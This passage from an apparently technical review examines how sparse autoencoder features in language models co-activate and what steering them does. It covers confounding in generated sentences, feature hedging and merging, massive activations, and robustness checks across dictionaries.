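| Gemma 2 2B | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Co-activation alone was a weak predictor, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.28 across eight outcomes in these three models. It did best at predicting the effective number of later features over which the change was spread. There it outperformed geometry in all three models, slightly in some cases and clearly in others.

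The evidence for co-activation was somewhat stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. After Duan adjusted stability for the size of the steering effect and the feature's usual activation, its correlation with co-activation was 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for geometry. With a dictionary four times as large and an adjustment for effect size, the correlations were about 0.27 for co-activation and 0.11 for geometry.

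The estimates of co-activation were also noisy. Duan recorded firing at the last token of 2,048 passages from Wikipedia, and the sampled features fired on about 1% to 2% of them. In GPT-2, a typical feature's joint firing rates therefore came from about 18 passages. A larger and more varied corpus might give better predictions.

These predictors describe how widely a feature co-activates, not which features it co-activates with, so the study does not show whether steering a feature disturbs the particular features that fire with it. One could test this by ranking the later features by how often they fire with the steered feature and checking whether the highest-ranked ones change most. Comparing these with other features that fire on the same kind of text would show whether co-activation predicts the changes beyond what shared context predicts.

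### When an intervention misleads

Setting a feature by hand can put the model in a state that no text would produce. In the biographies, for example, switching off a feature for female pronouns leaves features for women's names active. Ameisen and colleagues often went further and reversed the sign of an activation, although their features' activations are never negative in normal use.

One of their addition experiments shows why the details of such results should be interpreted with caution. For 36 + 59, reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and reversing the features for the 9 changed it to 91. The first result could be explained by the model adding the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

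Setting features to the values they take on a real text is a milder intervention, and Marks and colleagues did this for their grammar prompts. Each value then occurs naturally on its own, but it may not occur naturally in combination with the rest of the prompt.

The dictionary also misses part of the model's activity. An activation vector equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and removing a feature leaves the error in place. If the error contains information about the removed feature's concept, the model can still use it. In a translation experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced their SAEs with transcoders and could identify influential components for only seven words. On some prompts, the output stayed the same even after they removed essentially all the most active features. They attribute this at least partly to the error. Marks and colleagues include the errors in their circuits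 as separate items, which shows where the errors matter but not what they represent.

Backup routes can hide connections between features as well as effects on the output. Suppose a later feature has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5u + 1.5v - 1)$, where the earlier features $u$ and $v$ both have activation 2. Removing $u$ lowers the later feature's activation from 5 to 2. A researcher who checks only whether the later feature still fires would conclude that $u$ has no influence on it. It is therefore better to record how strongly the feature fires.

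A link between features can also depend on attention. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so they could not detect a feature that acts by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, their graph showed that the answer "B" came from the option's label, but not how the model picked that option.

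A connection found on one prompt may be absent from another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Testing a link between two features on one of these prompts would provide little evidence about prompts where either feature is inactive.

Other connections may generalize better. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for two sentence types, "The girl that the teacher sees has" and "The secretaries near the cars have", shared over 85% of their features in both models. The overlap with simpler sentences was smaller. Even within one sentence type, Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of their evaluation, because features in early layers often respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

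## Generated sentences: a common cause set by the experimenter

In the biographies, gender and profession were either perfectly correlated or uncorrelated. With generated text, researchers can set a correlation anywhere in between and find where a method starts to fail. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by choosing templates and words at random.

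Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has labels for four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science, and "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news.

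By default, one property gives no information about another. To correlate science with positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues sampled positive sentences about science more often. In the resulting causal graph, the sampling rule is a common cause of domain and sentiment, with an arrow to each. Arrows also run from all four properties to the words, from the words to the language model's activations, and from the activations to the features. An SAE receives only the activations, so it has no direct access to the sampling rule.

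The table shows what different correlations mean if science and positive sentiment each make up a quarter of the sentences.

| Correlation | Science sentences that are positive | Other sentences that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Only the SAEs and probes were trained on the correlated sentences. A probe here is a linear classifier trained with labels to detect one value, such as past tense. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed fixed, so the activations for a given sentence never changed. If the results get worse as the correlation rises, the cause must be the SAE or the probe. The experiment does not test what happens when the language model itself is trained on correlated text.

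### Scores on balanced sentences

Mueller and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, SpADE, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). SpADE's activations depend on the distance between the activation vector and a set of learned points, while SSAEs learn from the differences between the activation vectors of two sentences.

Their main score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value of each property, they found the feature whose activation correlated most with it in the training sentences. They then measured that feature's correlation with the same value in the test sentences, where the properties are uncorrelated, and averaged the results. An MCC of 1 means every value has a feature that correlates perfectly with it in the test sentences.

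The balanced test sentences can show that a feature selected for sentiment doesn't track sentiment. Suppose an SAE is trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment have a correlation of 0.9, and it has a perfect science feature but no sentiment feature. In those sentences, the science feature has the same correlation with positive sentiment, so the procedure selects it for both science and sentiment. In the test sentences, its correlation with positive sentiment drops to zero.

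Two further scores describe how features and properties match up. Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each property from all the features and recorded how important each feature was. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s importance that goes to property $j$, and there are $K$ properties, the feature's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

With four properties, a feature that helps predict only one scores 1, a feature equally important for two scores 0.5, and a feature equally important for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to how one property's importance is divided among the features. In a dictionary of 100 features, a property that depends on one feature scores 1 and a property that depends equally on ten scores 0.5.

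Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. The MCC of probes and SpADE was steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell, while that of SSAEs stayed about the same even at complete correlation. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead.

For every kind of SAE, disentanglement was high (most features tracked a single property) but completeness was low (each property was spread over many features). When a classifier could use only a limited number of features, adding more generally made little difference beyond about ten, but with ReLU SAEs even 50 were not enough to reach that point.

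The grammar may account for some of this spread. It expresses sentiment largely through words such as "brilliant" and "discredited", and an SAE may have a separate feature for each word. If each positive sentence contained one of ten equally common adjectives, a feature for one adjective would correlate at only 0.26 with positive sentiment. Completeness would be low because the features respond to individual words, even if no feature represented part of a broader concept of positivity.

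The flat result for SSAEs is also weaker evidence than it seems. At complete correlation, no training sentence shows science without positive sentiment, or the reverse, so a method needs further assumptions to separate them. In balanced sentences, a merged feature that fires when either value is present would still correlate at 0.58 with science and 0.71 with positive sentiment. An SAE could therefore merge the two and keep a respectable MCC.

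Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested these scores on artificial representations whose structure they knew. The MCC fell from about 0.85 when they spread each property over two numbers to about 0.65 when they spread it over ten, although the numbers together still determined the property. Low completeness could therefore explain why the SAEs' MCCs were far from 1.

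Disentanglement had the opposite problem. For a representation that mixed all the properties together, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 numbers per property to 0.80 with ten. An SAE has far more than ten features per property, so high disentanglement is only moderate evidence of separation. But size alone does not seem to explain the SAEs' high disentanglement, because the models' own activation vectors also have many more numbers than the grammar has properties, but scored lower.

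### Steering one property moves the others

Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature selected for each value, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training sentences. They measured the effect with new probes at the model's final layer. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when they steer the feature for value $i$. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The two scores are

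$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

where the sums cover only values of other properties. Selectivity is high if a feature mainly affects its own value, and independence is high if other features have little effect on that value.

For example, if steering the science feature changes the log-odds of science by 2 and the log-odds of each of the seven values for voice, tense and sentiment by 1, its selectivity is 2/7, or 0.29. A feature that changed all of these log-odds equally would score 1/7, or 0.14. The table gives the average scores, with the best single score in parentheses.

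| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
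| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

All the averages are below 1, so the combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect, even when the SAE was trained on almost uncorrelated sentences. Raising the correlation to 0.9 made no consistent difference, since six of the twelve averages fell and six rose.

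The side effects may occur because the feature that best detects a property in the input isn't the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probes. The effects became larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, so the choice of features does not explain the side effects.

They also steered two features at once. If the features do not interact, the combined effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, if the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and the positive feature raises them by 1.5, steering both should raise them by 3.5. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00. In the example above, the features do not interact, but the positive feature still has a large effect on science.

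This result is probably unavoidable for SSAEs, because they operate at the final layer, where the probes are. Steering two features there adds two vectors, and a linear probe's score for the sum of two changes must equal the sum of its scores for each. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which operate at a middle layer, because later layers could have made the features interact.

### Separate features with entangled effects

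An SAE can have high disentanglement and low selectivity because the two depend on different parts of it. The encoder determines what activates a feature, and the decoder determines what steering adds to the model's activity. Suppose science has the direction (1, 0) and positive sentiment has the direction (0, 1). A feature with the encoder direction (1, 0) responds only to science. If its decoder direction is (1, 0.5), raising the feature by 2 also adds 1 to positive sentiment.

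An SAE might learn such a direction from correlated sentences, but that cannot explain the side effects in SAEs trained at a correlation of 0.1. Later layers might turn a change in only one property into changes in several. The steering may also have been too strong. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much any large change affects the probes.

Conversely, correlated training data need not merge features. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 means that more than six in ten science sentences are positive, yet some methods tracked the properties as well as before. The few exceptions in the data can be enough for a method to learn to tell the properties apart. In other experiments, SAEs did merge correlated features, particularly when the dictionary was small. Mueller and colleagues report that steering SAEs trained on completely correlated data tended to change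 several properties in the generated text, so complete correlation seems to have had some effect here too. In one example, steering Gemma toward science after "Once upon a time" produced a "brave little girl" with a heart condition.

Mueller and colleagues did not build co-activation maps, but in their data, a feature that detected science perfectly and one that detected positive sentiment perfectly would have a phi equal to the correlation set by the sampling rule. That correlation was 0.9 in the most correlated training sentences used for the steering table and 0 in the test sentences. A high phi would therefore not show that the features were merged, and steering could still have side effects even if phi were 0.

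### From the grammar to natural text

Sentences from a grammar are much less varied than natural text. The four properties are also easy to label and have only two to four values each, unlike temperature or degree of certainty. The experiment correlates only one pair of properties, whereas a corpus such as the Pile has many overlapping correlations. So the exact correlation at which a method starts to fail, about 0.5 here, may not apply elsewhere.

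Other experiments have found the same gap between detecting a property and controlling it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and Krueger (2024) trained small models on artificial languages, including a simple grammar of English. Some SAE features correlated with properties of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation, whereas the features in Mueller and colleagues' experiment affected too many properties.

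The choice of SAE also changes which features fire together, even when the model and the sentences stay the same. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on the same small models, which had learned from one English grammar. In every kind except SpADE, some features for different parts of speech fired together.

Steering also has side effects on ordinary prompts and in larger models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B toward behaviors such as thoroughness and concision. Their steering directions were differences between average activations on contrasting prompts, so the results do not directly concern SAE features. Another language model rated the generated text for 67 behaviors, without relying on probes. Steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the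 pairs tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

Some effects had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The signs were opposite in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. A score without a direction, such as phi, could not predict both effects correctly.

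Behaviors also varied together differently without steering. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the steering effects, while the strongest pattern in unsteered text accounted for only 9% to 10%. Co-occurrence in a model's ordinary output was therefore a poor guide to which behaviors changed together under steering.

### Planting links as well as a common cause

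The experimenter built confounding into the generated sentences but no links between features, so the sentences can be used to test whether a co-activation method rejects false links, but not whether it finds real ones.

A researcher could add a link by hand. Take an early feature for science and a later feature for positive sentiment, with both SAEs fixed. While the model runs, a short program switches on the later feature in a random half of the sentences where the early one fires. The researcher can then turn the link on or off and separately change the correlation between science and positive sentiment. If both features are perfect detectors and each property occurs in a quarter of the sentences, phi has these values:

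| | Uncorrelated sentences | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 0.50 |
| Link added | 0.34 | 0.65 |

No cutoff for phi gives the right answer in all four cases, because a confounded pair with no link scores higher than a linked pair without confounding. Ablating the early feature would distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones, because it weakens the later feature only when the link is on. Stratifying by whether the sentence is positive would also work, since in sentences that are not positive, the later feature fires only because of the link. The researcher should withhold the labels from methods designed to work without them, such as the Ising model.

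Each method needs two scores, the share of planted links that it finds and the share of merely confounded pairs that it reports as links. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) tested a method that estimates the probability of each link in a small causal network. In one case, adding a hidden common cause raised the probability of a false link from 0.02 to 0.83, while the average for true links barely changed (0.85 and 0.87), so checking only the true links would have missed the failure. With more data, even weaker confounding led the method to favor the false link, so the test should include several corpus sizes.

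A larger test could start from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates activation vectors directly from 16,384 known features, without a language model. Twenty-five hidden factors make some features fire together, which provides the confounding. Separately, 10,880 features form trees with 10,752 links between parents and children. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". These links are dependences in the generated data, not steps in a model's computation, so the test would complement the hand-made link. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point to InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic models for testing methods that look for circuits.

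The dictionary has about 134 million pairs of features, so a method that wrongly reports 0.1% of unlinked pairs would return about 134,000 false links. Even if it found every real link, only about 7% of its reported links would be correct. The scoring rules must specify how to treat indirect relations. A grandparent and grandchild are associated through the parent between them, and children of the same parent share a common cause but exclude each other.

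Each method should be run first on the true record of which features fired, then on the features of an SAE trained on the same activations. The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested detected known features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of reported firings that are real with the share of real firings detected. If a method finds a link in the true record but misses it in the SAE's record, the SAE caused the miss, and a better statistical control would not recover the link.

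## Words that occur together: how data correlations enter models and dictionaries

Language models and SAEs both learn from texts, so correlations in their training data can shape the directions and features that researchers later measure on other texts. Controls for the input distribution usually assume instead that a correlation belongs either to the texts or to the model.

### How compression aligns related words

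Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this process in a network small enough to analyze in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each passage, they made a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 common words it contained. They then trained a network to compress each list into far fewer numbers (1,000 in one experiment) and reconstruct the list from them. The network stands in for the language model, not for an SAE, because it compresses its input.

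The network gives each word $i$ a direction $w_i$. If $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum is interference from other words whose directions overlap with $w_i$. Earlier work mostly treated interference as noise, which a negative bias and the ReLU can remove. Prieto and colleagues show that interference improves the reconstruction when the words tend to occur together.

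A small case shows why. Suppose the network has a single number in which to store two words, each present in 10% of passages. In one corpus the words are correlated, occurring together in 8% of passages and each alone in 2%. In another they are independent, occurring together in 1% and each alone in 9%. With biases at zero, three arrangements have these average squared errors:

| Arrangement | Total squared length | Error, correlated words | Error, independent words |
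|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, length 0.71 each | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Opposite directions, length 1 each | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| One word stored, the other ignored | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the words share a direction, each contributes half of its own reconstruction and half of the other's. If a passage contains both words, the model reconstructs them perfectly, but if it contains only one, the model outputs 0.5 for both. When the words have opposite directions, the model reconstructs a single word perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative value for the other, but two words cancel. A shared direction is therefore best for the correlated words, and opposite directions are best for the independent ones.

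Sharing also needs smaller weights. If each of $n$ words has a direction of length about 1, the total squared length is about $n$. If the network projects the words onto the $m$ main directions of variation in the data, the total is only $m$. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favors sharing, as does a tight bottleneck, which has few numbers for many words. When Prieto and colleagues used 200 numbers for 10,000 words, the directions formed clusters for subjects such as sports. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers but reappeared when they added weight decay.

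The months of the year show the effect. In Wikipedia, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". The twelve months form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main directions of variation, both in the raw word lists and in the learned directions. The learned direction for "Christmas" points toward the months it occurs with. When "Christmas" is the only input word, the network outputs 0.2 for it instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out passages that contain "Christmas", other words such as "December" improve its reconstruction. When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network does not wrongly output "Christmas".

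### Why matching geometry is weak evidence

"December" and "Christmas" are correlated in Wikipedia, and training turned that correlation into a connection in this network's weights. Removing "December" from the input would lower the reconstruction of "Christmas", so an intervention would correctly show a link in the model.

The same process weakens a common argument for feature groups. On the Pile, Li and colleagues found that features that fire together also tend to have similar directions. If correlations in the training data can align directions, and similar correlations in the test corpus make the features fire together, the two observations have a common source. In that case, their agreement is not independent evidence that one feature affects the other or that the model uses them together.

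This explanation is plausible for language models but has not been established. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But they trained it to list the words that had already appeared, which rewards storing words much as the original task does. Training a model to predict the next word could produce a different geometry.

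Even words that the network represented poorly, capturing less than 30% of their variance, formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned roughly which other words each one belonged with, but could not reliably detect whether the word itself was present. A feature's position among medical features is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that specific concept accurately.

Geometry is more informative when co-occurrence cannot explain it. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the inputs had no correlations that could produce the geometry. The learned directions still contained a map, which came from the task. A linear probe used it to predict the coordinates of cities outside the probe's training set with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The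 network depended on this map, since keeping only the map coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

### Features that pick up a second concept

An SAE can add correlations of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts, an effect they call hedging. Their simplest example has two concepts with perpendicular directions and an SAE with a single feature.

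Suppose one concept occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with a second concept on another 10%, and the second never occurs alone. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A feature with direction (1, 0) reconstructs the first concept perfectly and misses the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the direction rotates to (0.96, 0.29), the error rises from 0 to 0.08 on tokens with only the first concept but falls from 1 to 0.45 on tokens with both. The average error drops to 0.07, so training favors the mixed feature.

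If the second concept occurs only with the first, a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the mixed feature fires on the same tokens as the pure one. If the second concept can also occur alone, a strong enough penalty can keep the feature pure, at least when the correlation is weak. When the concepts are negatively correlated, the feature picks up a negative amount of the second.

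To look for hedging in SAEs for language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. They then compared its original features with those of a copy trained equally long without the additions. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, it should have changed along the new feature's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, these changes were largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but they still exceeded chance in SAEs with 65,536. In a separate case study, they added one feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

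A dictionary with enough features can have the same problem if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five concepts that each occurred on 40% of tokens, so a token had two on average. The first concept was correlated with each of the other four, which were not correlated with each other. An SAE with five features learned all the concepts correctly when it could use an average of two features per token. When that average was limited to 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

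Reconstruction error does not reveal the mistake. In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so someone choosing the dictionary with the lower error would reject the correct one.

This may affect co-activation, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not measure that in these experiments. In the five-concept example, a token with only the shared concept could raise the encoder sums of the other four features. Some of those four might then fire together even though their concepts are uncorrelated. The limit on active features would suppress part of this effect.

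### When one feature for two concepts is cheaper

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, calculated when an SAE benefits from merging two concepts completely. In their example, there are three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two features, both of which may fire on the same token. One dictionary represents $j$ and $k$ separately and omits $i$. The other has one feature for $i$ and $j$ together and another for $k$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are present, and define the other probabilities in the same way. The merged dictionary has the lower error when

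$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. Merging therefore gives a lower loss than omitting $i$ when $i$ is present on more than half of the tokens that contain $j$.

This condition depends on joint occurrence, not correlation. If two concepts occur independently, each on 80% of tokens, their correlation is zero but the condition holds. If each occurs on 1% of tokens, and 40% of the tokens with one also contain the other, their correlation (phi) is 0.39 but the condition fails. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that earlier accounts based on correlation are at best an approximation.

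Chanin and colleagues, however, found that independent concepts stayed separate. Biases may explain much of the difference. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues used had a decoder bias that absorbed the average amount of the missing concept, so the feature mainly had to account for variation around that average. Mencattini and colleagues set all biases to zero. They also considered only features that contain a concept fully or not at all, whereas hedging can add a small part of one.

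If two concepts are merged into one feature, there is no pair of features to count, so a co-activation map may omit some of the concepts that occur together most often. The merged feature may also correlate with everything that accompanies either concept, making two otherwise unrelated groups appear connected.

### Overlap in the encoder

Even when each concept has its own feature, one concept can activate the other's feature through the encoder. The size of this effect depends on the dot product of feature $i$'s encoder direction and feature $j$'s decoder direction. If the dot product is 0.3 and feature $j$ has an activation of 5, feature $j$ adds 1.5 to feature $i$'s encoder sum. If feature $i$ has a bias of −1 and nothing else affects it, it fires at 0.5 even though its own concept is absent. The two features would then fire together on any corpus that contains concept $j$.

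*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* measured these products in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. When the encoder and decoder had separate weights, as in most SAEs, the products were close to zero for the feature pairs that activated together most. Many of these pairs still had somewhat similar decoder directions. Similar decoder directions are therefore poor evidence that one concept activates the other's feature.

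The result also makes it unlikely that encoder overlap explains the strongest co-activations in such SAEs, though overlap might explain some weaker ones. The study's theory takes the set of active features as given, so it does not estimate how often overlap makes an additional feature activate.

### One direction with almost all the variance

A few tokens, often including the first in a text, have activation vectors with extremely large entries, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these activations place between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models along a single direction.

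An SAE can reconstruct one direction in many ways. For the vector (10, 0), it could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 8.33. The sideways parts of the two features cancel. In a space with more dimensions, another run could use two features that lean sideways in a different direction. All of these reconstruct the vector perfectly, and a TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations.

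Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs from several random starts and counted two features as matching if the cosine of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In five of the most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The unmatched features mostly helped reconstruct the dominant direction. Their components in other directions cancel each other, and removing one feature disrupts this, so it can damage the model's predictions even if the feature doesn't represent an important concept.

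The study's counts suggest a strong effect on pairwise co-activation, which it did not measure. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens had unusually large activation vectors. On these tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with the dominant direction, compared with about three on ordinary tokens. The dictionary contained only about 67 such features, so a pair of them would, on average, both fire on roughly 89% of the large-vector tokens. If two of these features fired only on large-vector tokens, each on 94% of them and independently within that group, their phi would be 0.94.

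A co-activation map of such an SAE could therefore contain a tight group of features that share little except a few unusual tokens. The start-of-text marker that Clarke and colleagues excluded may be one such token. Such a group could also appear in every run, with different members each time.

The severity of the problem varies. In Gemma 2 2B, which several co-activation studies use, the dominant direction accounts for 78% of the variance, and 87% of the top 50 features had a match in another run. Some publicly released SAEs exclude special tokens or rescale the activation vectors, which reduces the influence of massive activations.

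### Repeating the analysis with other dictionaries

Removing the dominant direction is the easiest check, because it does not require training a new SAE. Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.7% to 3.9% of features whose squared cosine with that direction was at least 0.01. Of the 50 most important features that remained, 77.5% to 96% had a match in another run. Another option is to subtract the direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output. Researchers should not delete the direction from the language model itself, because doing so in Qwen2.5 7B raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

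If a co-activating group disappears after this step, massive activations probably produced it. If the group remains, shared context and the other explanations are still possible. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but works only in some models. It reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

Retraining the SAE from different random starts shows whether a pair of features depends on one run. It can't show whether the pair merely shares a context or is more closely related, because every run learns from the same correlated data. Researchers need to match individual features between runs, since a group may recur even when its members do not. Many features will have no match. Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44% to 68% of all features had one. They also cite Gerasimov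 and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur more reliably than the features themselves, so these spaces are worth comparing too.

Changing the width of the dictionary and the number of active features tests for hedging and merging. If two features fire together because both contain part of a missing concept, their association should weaken in a wider SAE that gives the concept its own feature. A merged feature might split in two, creating a pair that was absent from the smaller dictionary. Changing one setting at a time helps, because both alter how often features fire. Width alone may not remove the effect of massive activations. In GPT-2, about 65 features rebuilt the dominant direction whether the dictionary had its usual width, half of it or twice it. That number fell to 35 when 32 features were active instead of 64.

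Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to choose the number of active features. They measure how strongly activation vectors project onto features that should be inactive, and look for the setting where these projections are smallest. In the test with an average of 11 concepts per token, the projections were smallest with 11 active features. An association that persists across reasonable settings does not depend on the capacity of one dictionary, but it may still come from the mix of texts.

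Training the SAE on a different corpus tests whether its training data created the association. The language model should stay fixed, as it did in the experiment with generated sentences. For example, researchers could train one SAE on code and prose together and another on prose alone, match their features, and count how often the features in each SAE fire together on the same test texts. Any difference must come from the dictionaries, since the model and test texts are identical. Researchers would need to train SAEs from several random starts on each corpus to distinguish the effect of the data from ordinary variation between runs.

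Correlations that the language model learned during its own training would remain after all these checks. Testing for them requires retraining the model, which is practical mainly for small models. One model could be trained on the original corpus and another on an edited version in which "December" and "Christmas" each occur as often as before but rarely together. If the directions for the two words were aligned only in the first model, their co-occurrence in the corpus would explain the alignment. An intervention in that model could then show whether the "December" feature affects the "Christmas" feature.
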